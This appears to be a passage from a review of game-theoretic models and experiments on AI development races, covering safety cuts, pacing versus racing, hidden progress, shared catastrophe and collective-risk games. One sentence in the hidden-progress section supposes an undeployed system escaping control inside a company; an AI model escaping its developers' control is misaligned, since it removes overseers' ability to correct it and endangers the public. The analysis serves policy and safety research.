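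Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state gains little by cutting safety if the cut hardly affects who wins. Luck also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In a simulation with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous above about *m* = 6 and safer below it, where luck matters more. When two scores are level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points at *m* = 10 but by only 0.25 points at *m* = 1. States that know they are close together quickly lose their reason to cut safety as luck grows. With private information, the danger comes mostly from states that know they are weak and are probably well behind, and a little luck affects their choice much less. The threshold of 6 has no general significance, because at this *μ* and enmity the 2013 formulas give almost the same risk, about 49 per cent,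 with public and private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving they had them. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles fast. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The authors argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly disclosing its real numbers. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a small gap and set off a space race. These cases make the mechanism plausible but hardly test it. The authors selected one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information. Also, the main danger of a missile build-up is war, whereas the model is about accidents.

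The effect of publishing AI capabilities therefore depends on how predictable progress is. The authors expect *m* to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as successive AI models largely are. If so, the original warning still applies to developers who are close together. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can be dangerous, since a state that believes *m* is high will cut safety even if that belief is wrong.

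### More than one source of danger

The 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer that finishes second may also have tested or released dangerous systems. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. If both count equally, enmity is 0.9 and the states know nothing about their capabilities, each chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless the upper limit of 1 applies). Each chooses less because safety has become a public good. The loser is also likely to be the less careful of the two. If the loser's precautions matter too, the 2013 model therefore underestimates the danger.

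Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments, in which case too few enter the market. The race to the bottom thus depends on a large enough prize for finishing first, as OpenAI researchers also acknowledged in 2019.

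### The price of safety

Every precaution in the 2013 model costs speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let this vary. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Writing *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ for the two amounts, they assume

performance *p* = *BX*ₚ^β and safety *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ),

where *s* is now the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive it is at each task, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing power. The new element is θ, the "safety tax", which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. It can even be negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast and unsafe, so in that market better performance and better safety may come together.

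Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If it doubles its computing power for both purposes, the odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With θ = 2, its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 74 per cent, and with θ = 0.5, it rises to 83 per cent. If developers are identical, more expensive computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on AI chips could therefore make a race more dangerous if extra computing power helps safety research more than the systems' greater capability hinders it. The paper cites some early evidence that safety improves with scale on certain tests, but this evidence is far from enough to estimate θ for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

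Subsidies for one developer also have mixed effects. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on precautions. This agrees with the 2013 result that a long lead is safe. But a modest subsidy may just intensify the race, and if θ is low it can be better to help the weaker developer, which would otherwise have to neglect safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues obtained these results by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameters, so they are patterns in the computed cases rather than proven theorems. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake might still put performance first after its rivals dropped out.

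### More firms and a prize of negative value

In the 2013 model, each additional team brings its own capability, so a larger field also tends to have a stronger winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the two effects by dividing a fixed total of industry resources among more firms. Each firm then spends a larger share of its resources on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This confirms the earlier result that more competitors increase the risk, and removes the exception that arose when the best of many teams was likely to be strong. The paper's abstract does not address what firms know about one another, so it does not bear on the dispute over information.

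Its most original result is that above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose that a safe win is worth 20 to a firm, doom is worth −100, and the chance of doom is 30 per cent whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a rival's win is worth −30 to the firm, so it still wants to win. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where the worst outcome counts as 0 and winning therefore never has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, says in an article on the paper that this may be why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. Their behaviour is consistent with the model, but also with a belief that they would probably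 develop AGI more safely than others.

The same cutoff determines whether additional resources help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also reduce the chance of doom, since the firms have room to spend on safety, but with many firms they increase it. The paper suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, or creating a cautious public project. It also finds that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too. Mergers look attractive in all these models partly because the models leave out the concentration of power, which Katzke and Futerman count among the main dangers of a race.

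### Unequal and unknown enmity

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity and that everyone knows what it is. A leader that misjudges its rival's enmity can lose the race or raise the chance of disaster. With the earlier lead of 0.2, a leader that thinks its rival's enmity is 0.5 chooses 40 per cent safety. If the true figure is 1, the laggard overtakes it with a safety level just below 20 per cent. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster is about 80 per cent, much as it would have been without the mistake. If the leader instead thinks the enmity is 1 when it is 0.5, it chooses 20 per cent safety when it could have chosen 40 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

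Actors may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suppose that democracies fear it more than autocracies do, extrapolating from evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy is less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy because it responds to its rival's cuts to safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that helping the developer that fears disaster more can backfire, because its rival cuts safety to keep up, while the more fearful developer would not have cut much anyway. If one developer is instead careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve, subsidizing that developer reliably helps only when its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and when only the winner can cause a disaster.

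Roussel and colleagues changed the choice so that a state either puts safety first or races, with nothing in between. In their model, catastrophe can also be worse than losing. Two of the four possible outcomes, both states putting safety first and both racing, match the 2013 model. A third, called Trust, is a stag hunt, which has no counterpart in the original model, where the two-team race under public information has only one equilibrium. The all-or-nothing choice probably accounts for more of the difference than the worse catastrophe does, because the 2013 model also ranks disaster below a rival's safe win whenever enmity is less than 1.

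### A choice made only once

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that reduce their safety step by step in response to one another until they reach the equilibrium, but in their mathematics each team decides only once. If teams could respond to one another over time, they could also reward restraint, punish cuts or wait for safety research to advance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can learn to make a technology safer before they deploy it. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise its result, a larger lead reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high, whereas in the formula *D*/*e* a larger lead never increases the danger. The result on information also may not hold when firms can adjust their speed continually, because Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities then make restraint harder to sustain.

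## Racing and restraint over time

A developer that faces the same rival every year can base its next choice on the rival's last one. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example, each developer gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 5. Suppose the two play this game every year with no fixed end, and each values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. Each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, staying careful until the other races and then racing forever. Lasting care is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 and so on, which adds up to 40. A developer that races first gets 5 in the first year and 2 in every later year, worth 23 in all. Neither gains by racing first, so restraint holds without a regulator or a contract. With these payoffs, it holds as long as each developer values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this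 year's.

Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before. People who reciprocate in this way are careful when their opponent is careful, but they also race when their opponent races.

### The folk theorem and its limits

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than it could secure with all the others working against it. In the example, a developer can always secure a payoff of 2 by racing, so mutual care qualifies. Many worse patterns also qualify, such as both racing every other year, and permanent racing remains an equilibrium too, so the theorem doesn't show that restraint is likely.

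Mutual restraint also depends on developers being able to reward care and punish racing in later years. If both developers know that year ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by racing that year. Care in year nine then earns no reward, so both race in year nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both race from the first year.

A decisive win has a similar effect, because the winner no longer faces punishment. Suppose a developer that races alone for a year has a chance *w* of winning for good, after which it earns 10 a year. Breaking ranks is then worth 23 + 72*w*, which exceeds 40 once *w* is above about 24 per cent. The folk theorem therefore gives less reason to expect restraint if a technological lead can be turned into a decisive advantage, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats whether it can as a key issue.

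A disaster also ends the game, but the risk of one can weaken or strengthen restraint. If disaster can strike even while both developers are careful, the future is worth less, so promises about it give them less reason to hold back. If it can strike only when they race, it makes racing a harsher punishment. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each year of mutual racing, the value of racing forever falls from 20 to about 10.5. This makes the threat of racing a stronger deterrent, provided it is believable. A developer that punishes its rival by racing also endangers itself, and if the danger is great enough, it would rather not carry out the threat.

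### Two firms that choose their speed

The September 2026 paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, uses continuous time instead of yearly rounds. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.

A "safety threshold" marks the capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant rate *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the frontier is at or below the threshold there is no danger. Above it, the firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that has not happened yet, and this rate may grow with the distance between frontier and threshold. Until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, each firm earns profit at the rate

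exp(*aA*ₒwₙ − *bA*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ),

where the two *A*s are the firms' capabilities and *a* is greater than *b*. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *b*. If both advance at full speed, both firms' profits grow at rate *a* − *b*. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms care about nothing except profit. Any concern for the wider damage would make restraint easier.

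Fudenberg and Koh study two patterns of behaviour. Under the racing profile, both firms always develop at speed 1. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best moment to pause and wait for it. A leader that is too far above the threshold may never pause. Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and match its speed *g* once they reach it. They pause until safety catches up if they are somewhat above the threshold, but keep racing if they are far above it.

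### When pacing pays and when it lasts

Suppose both firms start on the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant *h*. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits. Per unit of current profit,

joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), and

joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)).

Pacing firms grow more slowly but face no danger. Racing firms grow faster, but the hazard acts like an extra discount rate. Pacing is worth more if

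*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing from 1 to *g*. If *a* − *b* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, this growth is 0.10. With time measured in years, joint pacing beats joint racing once the hazard exceeds 0.10 a year, which means about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster in the first year of racing.

This only compares two payoffs. What the firms will do depends on whether either would gain by changing its own speed, which gives a second cutoff. Suppose a leader is on the threshold and its rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*a*. The rival does not slow down, so the leader gets nothing back from it and *b* drops out. The leader therefore gains by slowing only if *h* > (1 − *g*)*a*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, the three regions are as follows.

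| Hazard per year | Condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | *h* < (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing |
| above 0.25 | *h* > (1 − *g*)*a* | pacing only |

In the lowest region, no threat can sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races from a tie gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, and that is more than pacing offers. In the middle region, both firms prefer the pacing outcome, but neither can reach it alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, and the leader ends up 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. The firms' situation is much like a stag hunt, and what they expect of each other determines the outcome.

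The label "pacing only" is somewhat stronger than the theorem. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in the highest region the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not, because a firm with a lead would want to slow down. Two firms that are exactly level don't have this reason to slow down, since if one slows alone, the other becomes the frontier and the danger is the same.

Pacing also has to start early enough. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a pause is worth less the longer safety research needs to catch up. With the discount rate of 0.3 and hazard of 0.20 used above, two tied firms will pause if safety research is less than about 1.6 years behind. If it is further behind, they keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had been at the threshold.

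These strategies depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider threats based on past behaviour, and find that a grim trigger works in the middle region for a much wider class of profit functions. It requires the hazard to stay at or below (1 − *g*)*a*, since above that level a firm might not want to carry out its threat to race. Strategies based on past behaviour can also support risky development. If *r* + *h* is less than *a*, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing, so cooperation that is more profitable for the firms may also be more dangerous.

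### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the hazard is constant, both cutoffs fall to zero as *g* approaches 1. At *g* = 0.9 they are 0.02 and 0.05, so pacing is the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.20, whereas both equilibria were possible at that hazard when *g* was 0.5.

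The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety research is almost as fast as the firms, a racing firm moves away from the threshold slowly, so the danger also builds slowly. Pacing then avoids less danger but also gives up less growth. With the figures used here, racing stops being an equilibrium at *g* = 0.5 when the hazard rises by more than about 0.25 per unit of distance. This cutoff falls to 0.05 as *g* approaches 1. If the hazard rises by less than 0.05 per unit, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research nearly keeps up with the firms.

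Making systems above the threshold less dangerous has a different effect from raising the threshold faster. Suppose a new technique cuts the constant hazard from 0.12 to 0.08. The firms could pace without danger at 0.12, but they can only race at 0.08, so the technique may have raised the yearly hazard from zero to 0.08.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find the same kind of "risk compensation" between states. Two states gain technical knowledge by chance, and in each period they choose whether to wait or to deploy a more or less powerful version of a technology. The more powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster. In an example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard waits, and above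 20 per cent the leader waits too. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to stop waiting and always deploy their most powerful version. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each case. Large improvements still help, because once both states always deploy their most powerful version they cannot become less cautious, and any further improvement reduces the risk.

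### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that the firms always see each other's capabilities. In practice, AI companies usually have internal models more capable than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The capability earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

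A firm that secretly speeds up from *g* to 1 can go on for a time *L* before its rival reacts. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and a rival that starts to race cannot take the lead away, because neither firm can go faster than 1. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable. In the lowest region pacing is impossible at any lag, and in the highest it can survive every lag. In the middle region there is a longest lag at which it holds. With the same figures as before, the paper's formula gives these values:

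| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | none |
| 0.12 | about 8 months |
| 0.15 | about 22 months |
| 0.20 | about 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | any lag |

The numbers depend on invented parameters, but their pattern suggests that secrecy matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms that disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how much openness they need. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

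This appears to contradict the one-shot models, in which learning that a rival is close can lead a team to cut safety. In those models, a team that sees its rival's capability can only use the information to decide how much risk to take. In the lag model, it can also respond if the rival speeds up, and the rival knows this in advance. The lag model leaves out one danger of secrecy because it treats undeployed systems as harmless. If a system could escape control inside the company, hidden progress would be dangerous even before it gave anyone an advantage.

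### When shared ruin does not deter

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the game ends when one of them does. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI is safe with a probability of 80 per cent, and a disaster costs each country 200. A safe AI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other. The expected payoffs are

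first: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10

second: −0.2 × 200 = −40.

If neither country deployed, each would get 0. But a country that expects the other to deploy will go first, because it expects to lose 10 by going first and 40 by going second. The expected loss from disaster is 40 either way, so it doesn't affect this choice. Going first is better whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster cost 1,000 instead of 200, the lower limit would still be 12.5, but the upper limit would rise to 262.5. In this model, a worse disaster therefore widens the range in which countries race at an expected loss, without slowing the race.

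Fear of disaster can even speed up deployment. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Letting the rival go first would mean an expected loss of 60, while deploying would mean an expected loss of 50 even if the AI were worth nothing to the country, so it would deploy.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would also wait, the right comparison is between −10 and 0, and the disaster counts in full. Tan accepts a version of this point. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would go back to weighing the prize against the risk.

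The probability of disaster does not cancel completely either, because an unsafe AI brings its owner no prize. If the chance of a safe AI fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to 20. This qualifies Tan's claim that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity's survival, will not slow the race. In his model, a warning shot would change nothing if countries learned only that failure is worse than they had thought, but it would have some effect if they learned that failure is more likely. In the model of pacing firms, the effect could be large, because the firms' estimate of the hazard could move into a range where pacing is possible.

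### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Whether a firm can restart after a pause has a large effect on the results. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), an earlier paper, studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, only development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both have stopped. With the profit function used above and a hazard that rises with capability, both firms stop when the hazard reaches *a*, but their joint profit would be highest if they stopped at *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, they stop at a hazard of 0.5 a year instead of 0.2. If one firm stopped at 0.2, its rival would continue alone to 0.5, and the first firm could not restart to punish it. If both can restart, as in the September paper, each can threaten to do so if the other continues. Companies can usually resume training after a pause, which favours the later model.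 The earlier model fits a firm that would lose its staff, investors or computing contracts by stopping.

How the prize is divided matters as much. In the model of pacing firms, the second firm still makes a profit, and a lead adds to the first firm's. In Tan's model, the second country gets nothing. If it keeps a share instead, the result changes quickly. With the figures above, a share of about 44 per cent raises the lower limit from 12.5 to 112.5, the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two countries together. With equal shares, neither country has a reason to hurry. Today's AI companies divide a market, as the pacing firms do, so the case for self-enforcing restraint is strongest now. It would weaken if they came to believe that the next system would decide who wins, and a company that expects this to happen has less reason to be patient beforehand.

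In *Safety Not Guaranteed* a win is also final, but states sometimes wait, even without threats from each other, because later versions of the technology are safer and losing is not as bad as a disaster. How long they wait depends on their enmity and on how far behind the laggard is. A laggard waits if it has little chance of success or does not much mind losing. The dangerous case, as the paper's public summary also indicates, is a laggard that is a bitter rival and has a workable but poorly understood version. It risks a disaster because it expects to lose otherwise, and the leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes one. A larger lead can therefore raise the danger in this model, though not in the one-shot model, because a laggard that caught up could compete with a safer version.

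A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. As with a grim trigger, the laggard risks losing future benefits if it breaks the pact, because the leader can then stop sharing.

What each side can observe affects all these results. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race but to provoke a sprint at the end, when a laggard sees that its rival is about to deploy. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news that a firm has stopped travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. Faster news usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find an exception when each firm suspects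 that the other is a type that never stops.

In another example, each firm gives the other about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to reach the other, stopping together at once is an equilibrium, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. Below 0.6 units, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement that a larger one would restore. Because this happens only in a narrow range and at a very low level of trust, it is a reason to make monitoring fast rather than to avoid it.

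At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. Like the later calls for pacing, the exchange does not show that either company would keep to a pause if it could secretly continue.

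### More than two firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, but its arithmetic suggests how adding more would change the result. Suppose a third firm cuts into each rival's profit as much as the second does. If all three race, profits grow at rate *a* − 2*b*, which is negative at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3. The firms would therefore gain from slowing together, however low the hazard. But a firm whose rivals all race still gains by slowing only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*, or 0.25. More competitors can thus increase what all firms would gain from joint restraint without giving any one of them more reason to slow first.

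Punishment also becomes less targeted as the number of firms grows. With two firms, a grim trigger punishes the firm that defected. With ten, it starts a race among all ten, including the eight that neither defected nor raised the alarm. One firm's error or one newcomer's refusal to show restraint is enough to start that race. The firms could instead punish only the defector, for example by refusing to share research with it, but they would need to know which firm it was.

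The number of firms matters less when stopping is final and everyone sees it at once. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on how far the firms go holds for any number of them. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and that each of them will expect the rest to follow, until the last firm left also prefers to stop. But if even one firm never stops, the danger remains. Tan says that shared ruin also cancels out in a race with many players, but he does not model one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe extend their model to three states and find that, at intermediate levels of enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

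In the model of pacing firms, the danger depends only on the most capable system. Firms well below the safety threshold can develop at full speed without adding to the danger, so a pact only has to include the frontier firms at first. The others must join by the time they catch up.

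## How people and language models behave in games with a shared catastrophe

The models described so far predict what players would do if they calculated correctly, and experiments can test whether people behave that way. Much of the relevant evidence comes from games about climate change, in which a group has to prevent a disaster together. More recent experiments put people and language models in imaginary AI races.

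### Reaching a target together

In a collective-risk game, each member of a group starts with some money and can give part of it towards a common target. Members keep what they have left if the group reaches the target, and risk losing it if the group falls short. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), students played this game in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20. In groups that missed the target, players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

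| Chance of loss after missing the target | Average payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if all give a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, the groups were right not to pay, because reaching the target cost more than the risk it removed. At 50 per cent, reaching the target gained them nothing on average, though a cautious player might still prefer a guaranteed €20. The disaster was clearly worth preventing only at 90 per cent, and half of the groups still failed to prevent it, mostly by a small margin. A near miss was the worst result, because the players had paid almost the full price and still faced the loss.

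At 90 per cent the game resembles a stag hunt with six players. If the other five give their fair shares, the sixth should too, because otherwise the group ends up €20 short. If the others give nothing, one player's €40 would be wasted because it cannot reach the target. Groups may therefore have failed because the players doubted each other, or because each waited for somebody else to make up the shortfall, so the failures aren't proof of selfishness.

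In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Determined free riders ignored the messages, but willing contributors were less likely to give up when the group fell behind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that players shared the effort unfairly in a version of the game where they started with different amounts of money, between €20 and €60.

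The heads of AI companies have an advantage over Milinski's anonymous students because they know each other, talk often and will meet again. But AI developers don't know the target, the odds or the possible loss, all of which the students knew exactly.

### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that players were almost certain to cooperate when they feared crossing a known danger threshold. Players cooperated about as much when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold lay, and therefore how much they had to do.

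Barrett and Dannenberg's next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how cooperation changes with the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. The 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a range centred on 150. Before choosing, the players announced how much they intended to contribute, but these announcements were not binding.

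Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and each of the other nine players gives 15 chips. The tenth player's 15 are then pivotal, which means that they decide whether the group succeeds. Without the last of them, the player saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only 1/*W*. To the player who buys it, that chip is worth

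15/*W* + 0.05.

An expensive chip costs €1, so it pays for itself only if the width *W* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. At a width of 20, the chip is worth only €0.80 to its buyer but €8 to the group, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had announced |
|---|---|---|---|
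| 150 | €15.05 (the 150th chip) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none for certain; 1 group slightly reduced the risk | 18% |

The results changed abruptly between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. Because the average threshold was always 150, the change must have come from the uncertainty about the threshold. The players' promises also became less reliable. They mostly announced what they intended to give when the threshold was known, but used their announcements mainly to encourage others to contribute when it was very uncertain.

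Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers lose control of it, so AI companies look more like the groups in the bottom rows. Fudenberg and Koh's model describes a favourable case, because its pacing firms know where the safety threshold is. Research that located the danger more precisely could help companies cooperate even if it did not reduce the danger. But a modest improvement in precision might achieve little. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid the catastrophe.

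The same formula also gives a reason for hope, because the largest width at which cooperation can last is proportional to the loss. If a disaster had cost each player €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been about 158 chips, and all five versions would have been within it. An existential catastrophe would be a far greater loss, so developers might cooperate despite great uncertainty. But this depends on how the loss that decision-makers themselves take into account compares with what they would give up by being careful, and an experiment with €15 at stake cannot measure either amount.

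### A race with a private risk

In the climate games nobody wins anything by finishing first. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts added a prize for this in the idealised AI race that they published in 2020. In each round, every company chooses between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe company advances by one step, and an Unsafe company advances by *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The companies divide a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed, and Safe companies also pay a cost *c*. If *k* of *N* companies choose Safe, the payoffs for the round are

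Safe: *b*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)) − *c*

Unsafe: *sb*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)).

Han and his co-authors studied which strategies would spread if companies imitated successful rivals. They found that private and common interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, so regulating every race could do harm.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and Han, tested people in a two-player version with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Each player gets 1 point in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds and has a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has advanced further then wins 100 points, or they split the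 prize if they are level.

A winner who has played Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything, including points from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe get an average of 61.2 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27.2 if it is 60 and 6.8 if it is 90. The game is a poor test of restraint at 10 per cent, because both players score slightly more by racing. At 90 per cent, both do far better by always choosing Safe, but a player can still gain by choosing Unsafe once. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and is worth about 99 points.

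Domingos and Han recruited participants online, and 340 people completed the race. Participants played companies competing for "technological supremacy", with a prize worth £2. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and neither came true. People were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and their attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people were not behaving as the first model had predicted.

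The better-known findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This suggests that carelessness spreads between competitors, but some pairs may have been less careful from the start. In a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

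The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). If a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The rules also give players who are behind an extra reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose gains an extra 1.4 points from every Unsafe round at no risk. An AI company that is far behind would still face a risk, because its system could cause an accident.

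The risk in this game is also private. A setback costs the winner its own earnings but not its rival's, whereas an existential catastrophe would ruin both. If ruin were shared, the danger might deter a player less when it expected its rival to be reckless anyway, as in Tan's model. The experiment doesn't test how people would respond to shared ruin, and the climate games don't test this in a race because they have no prize for finishing first.

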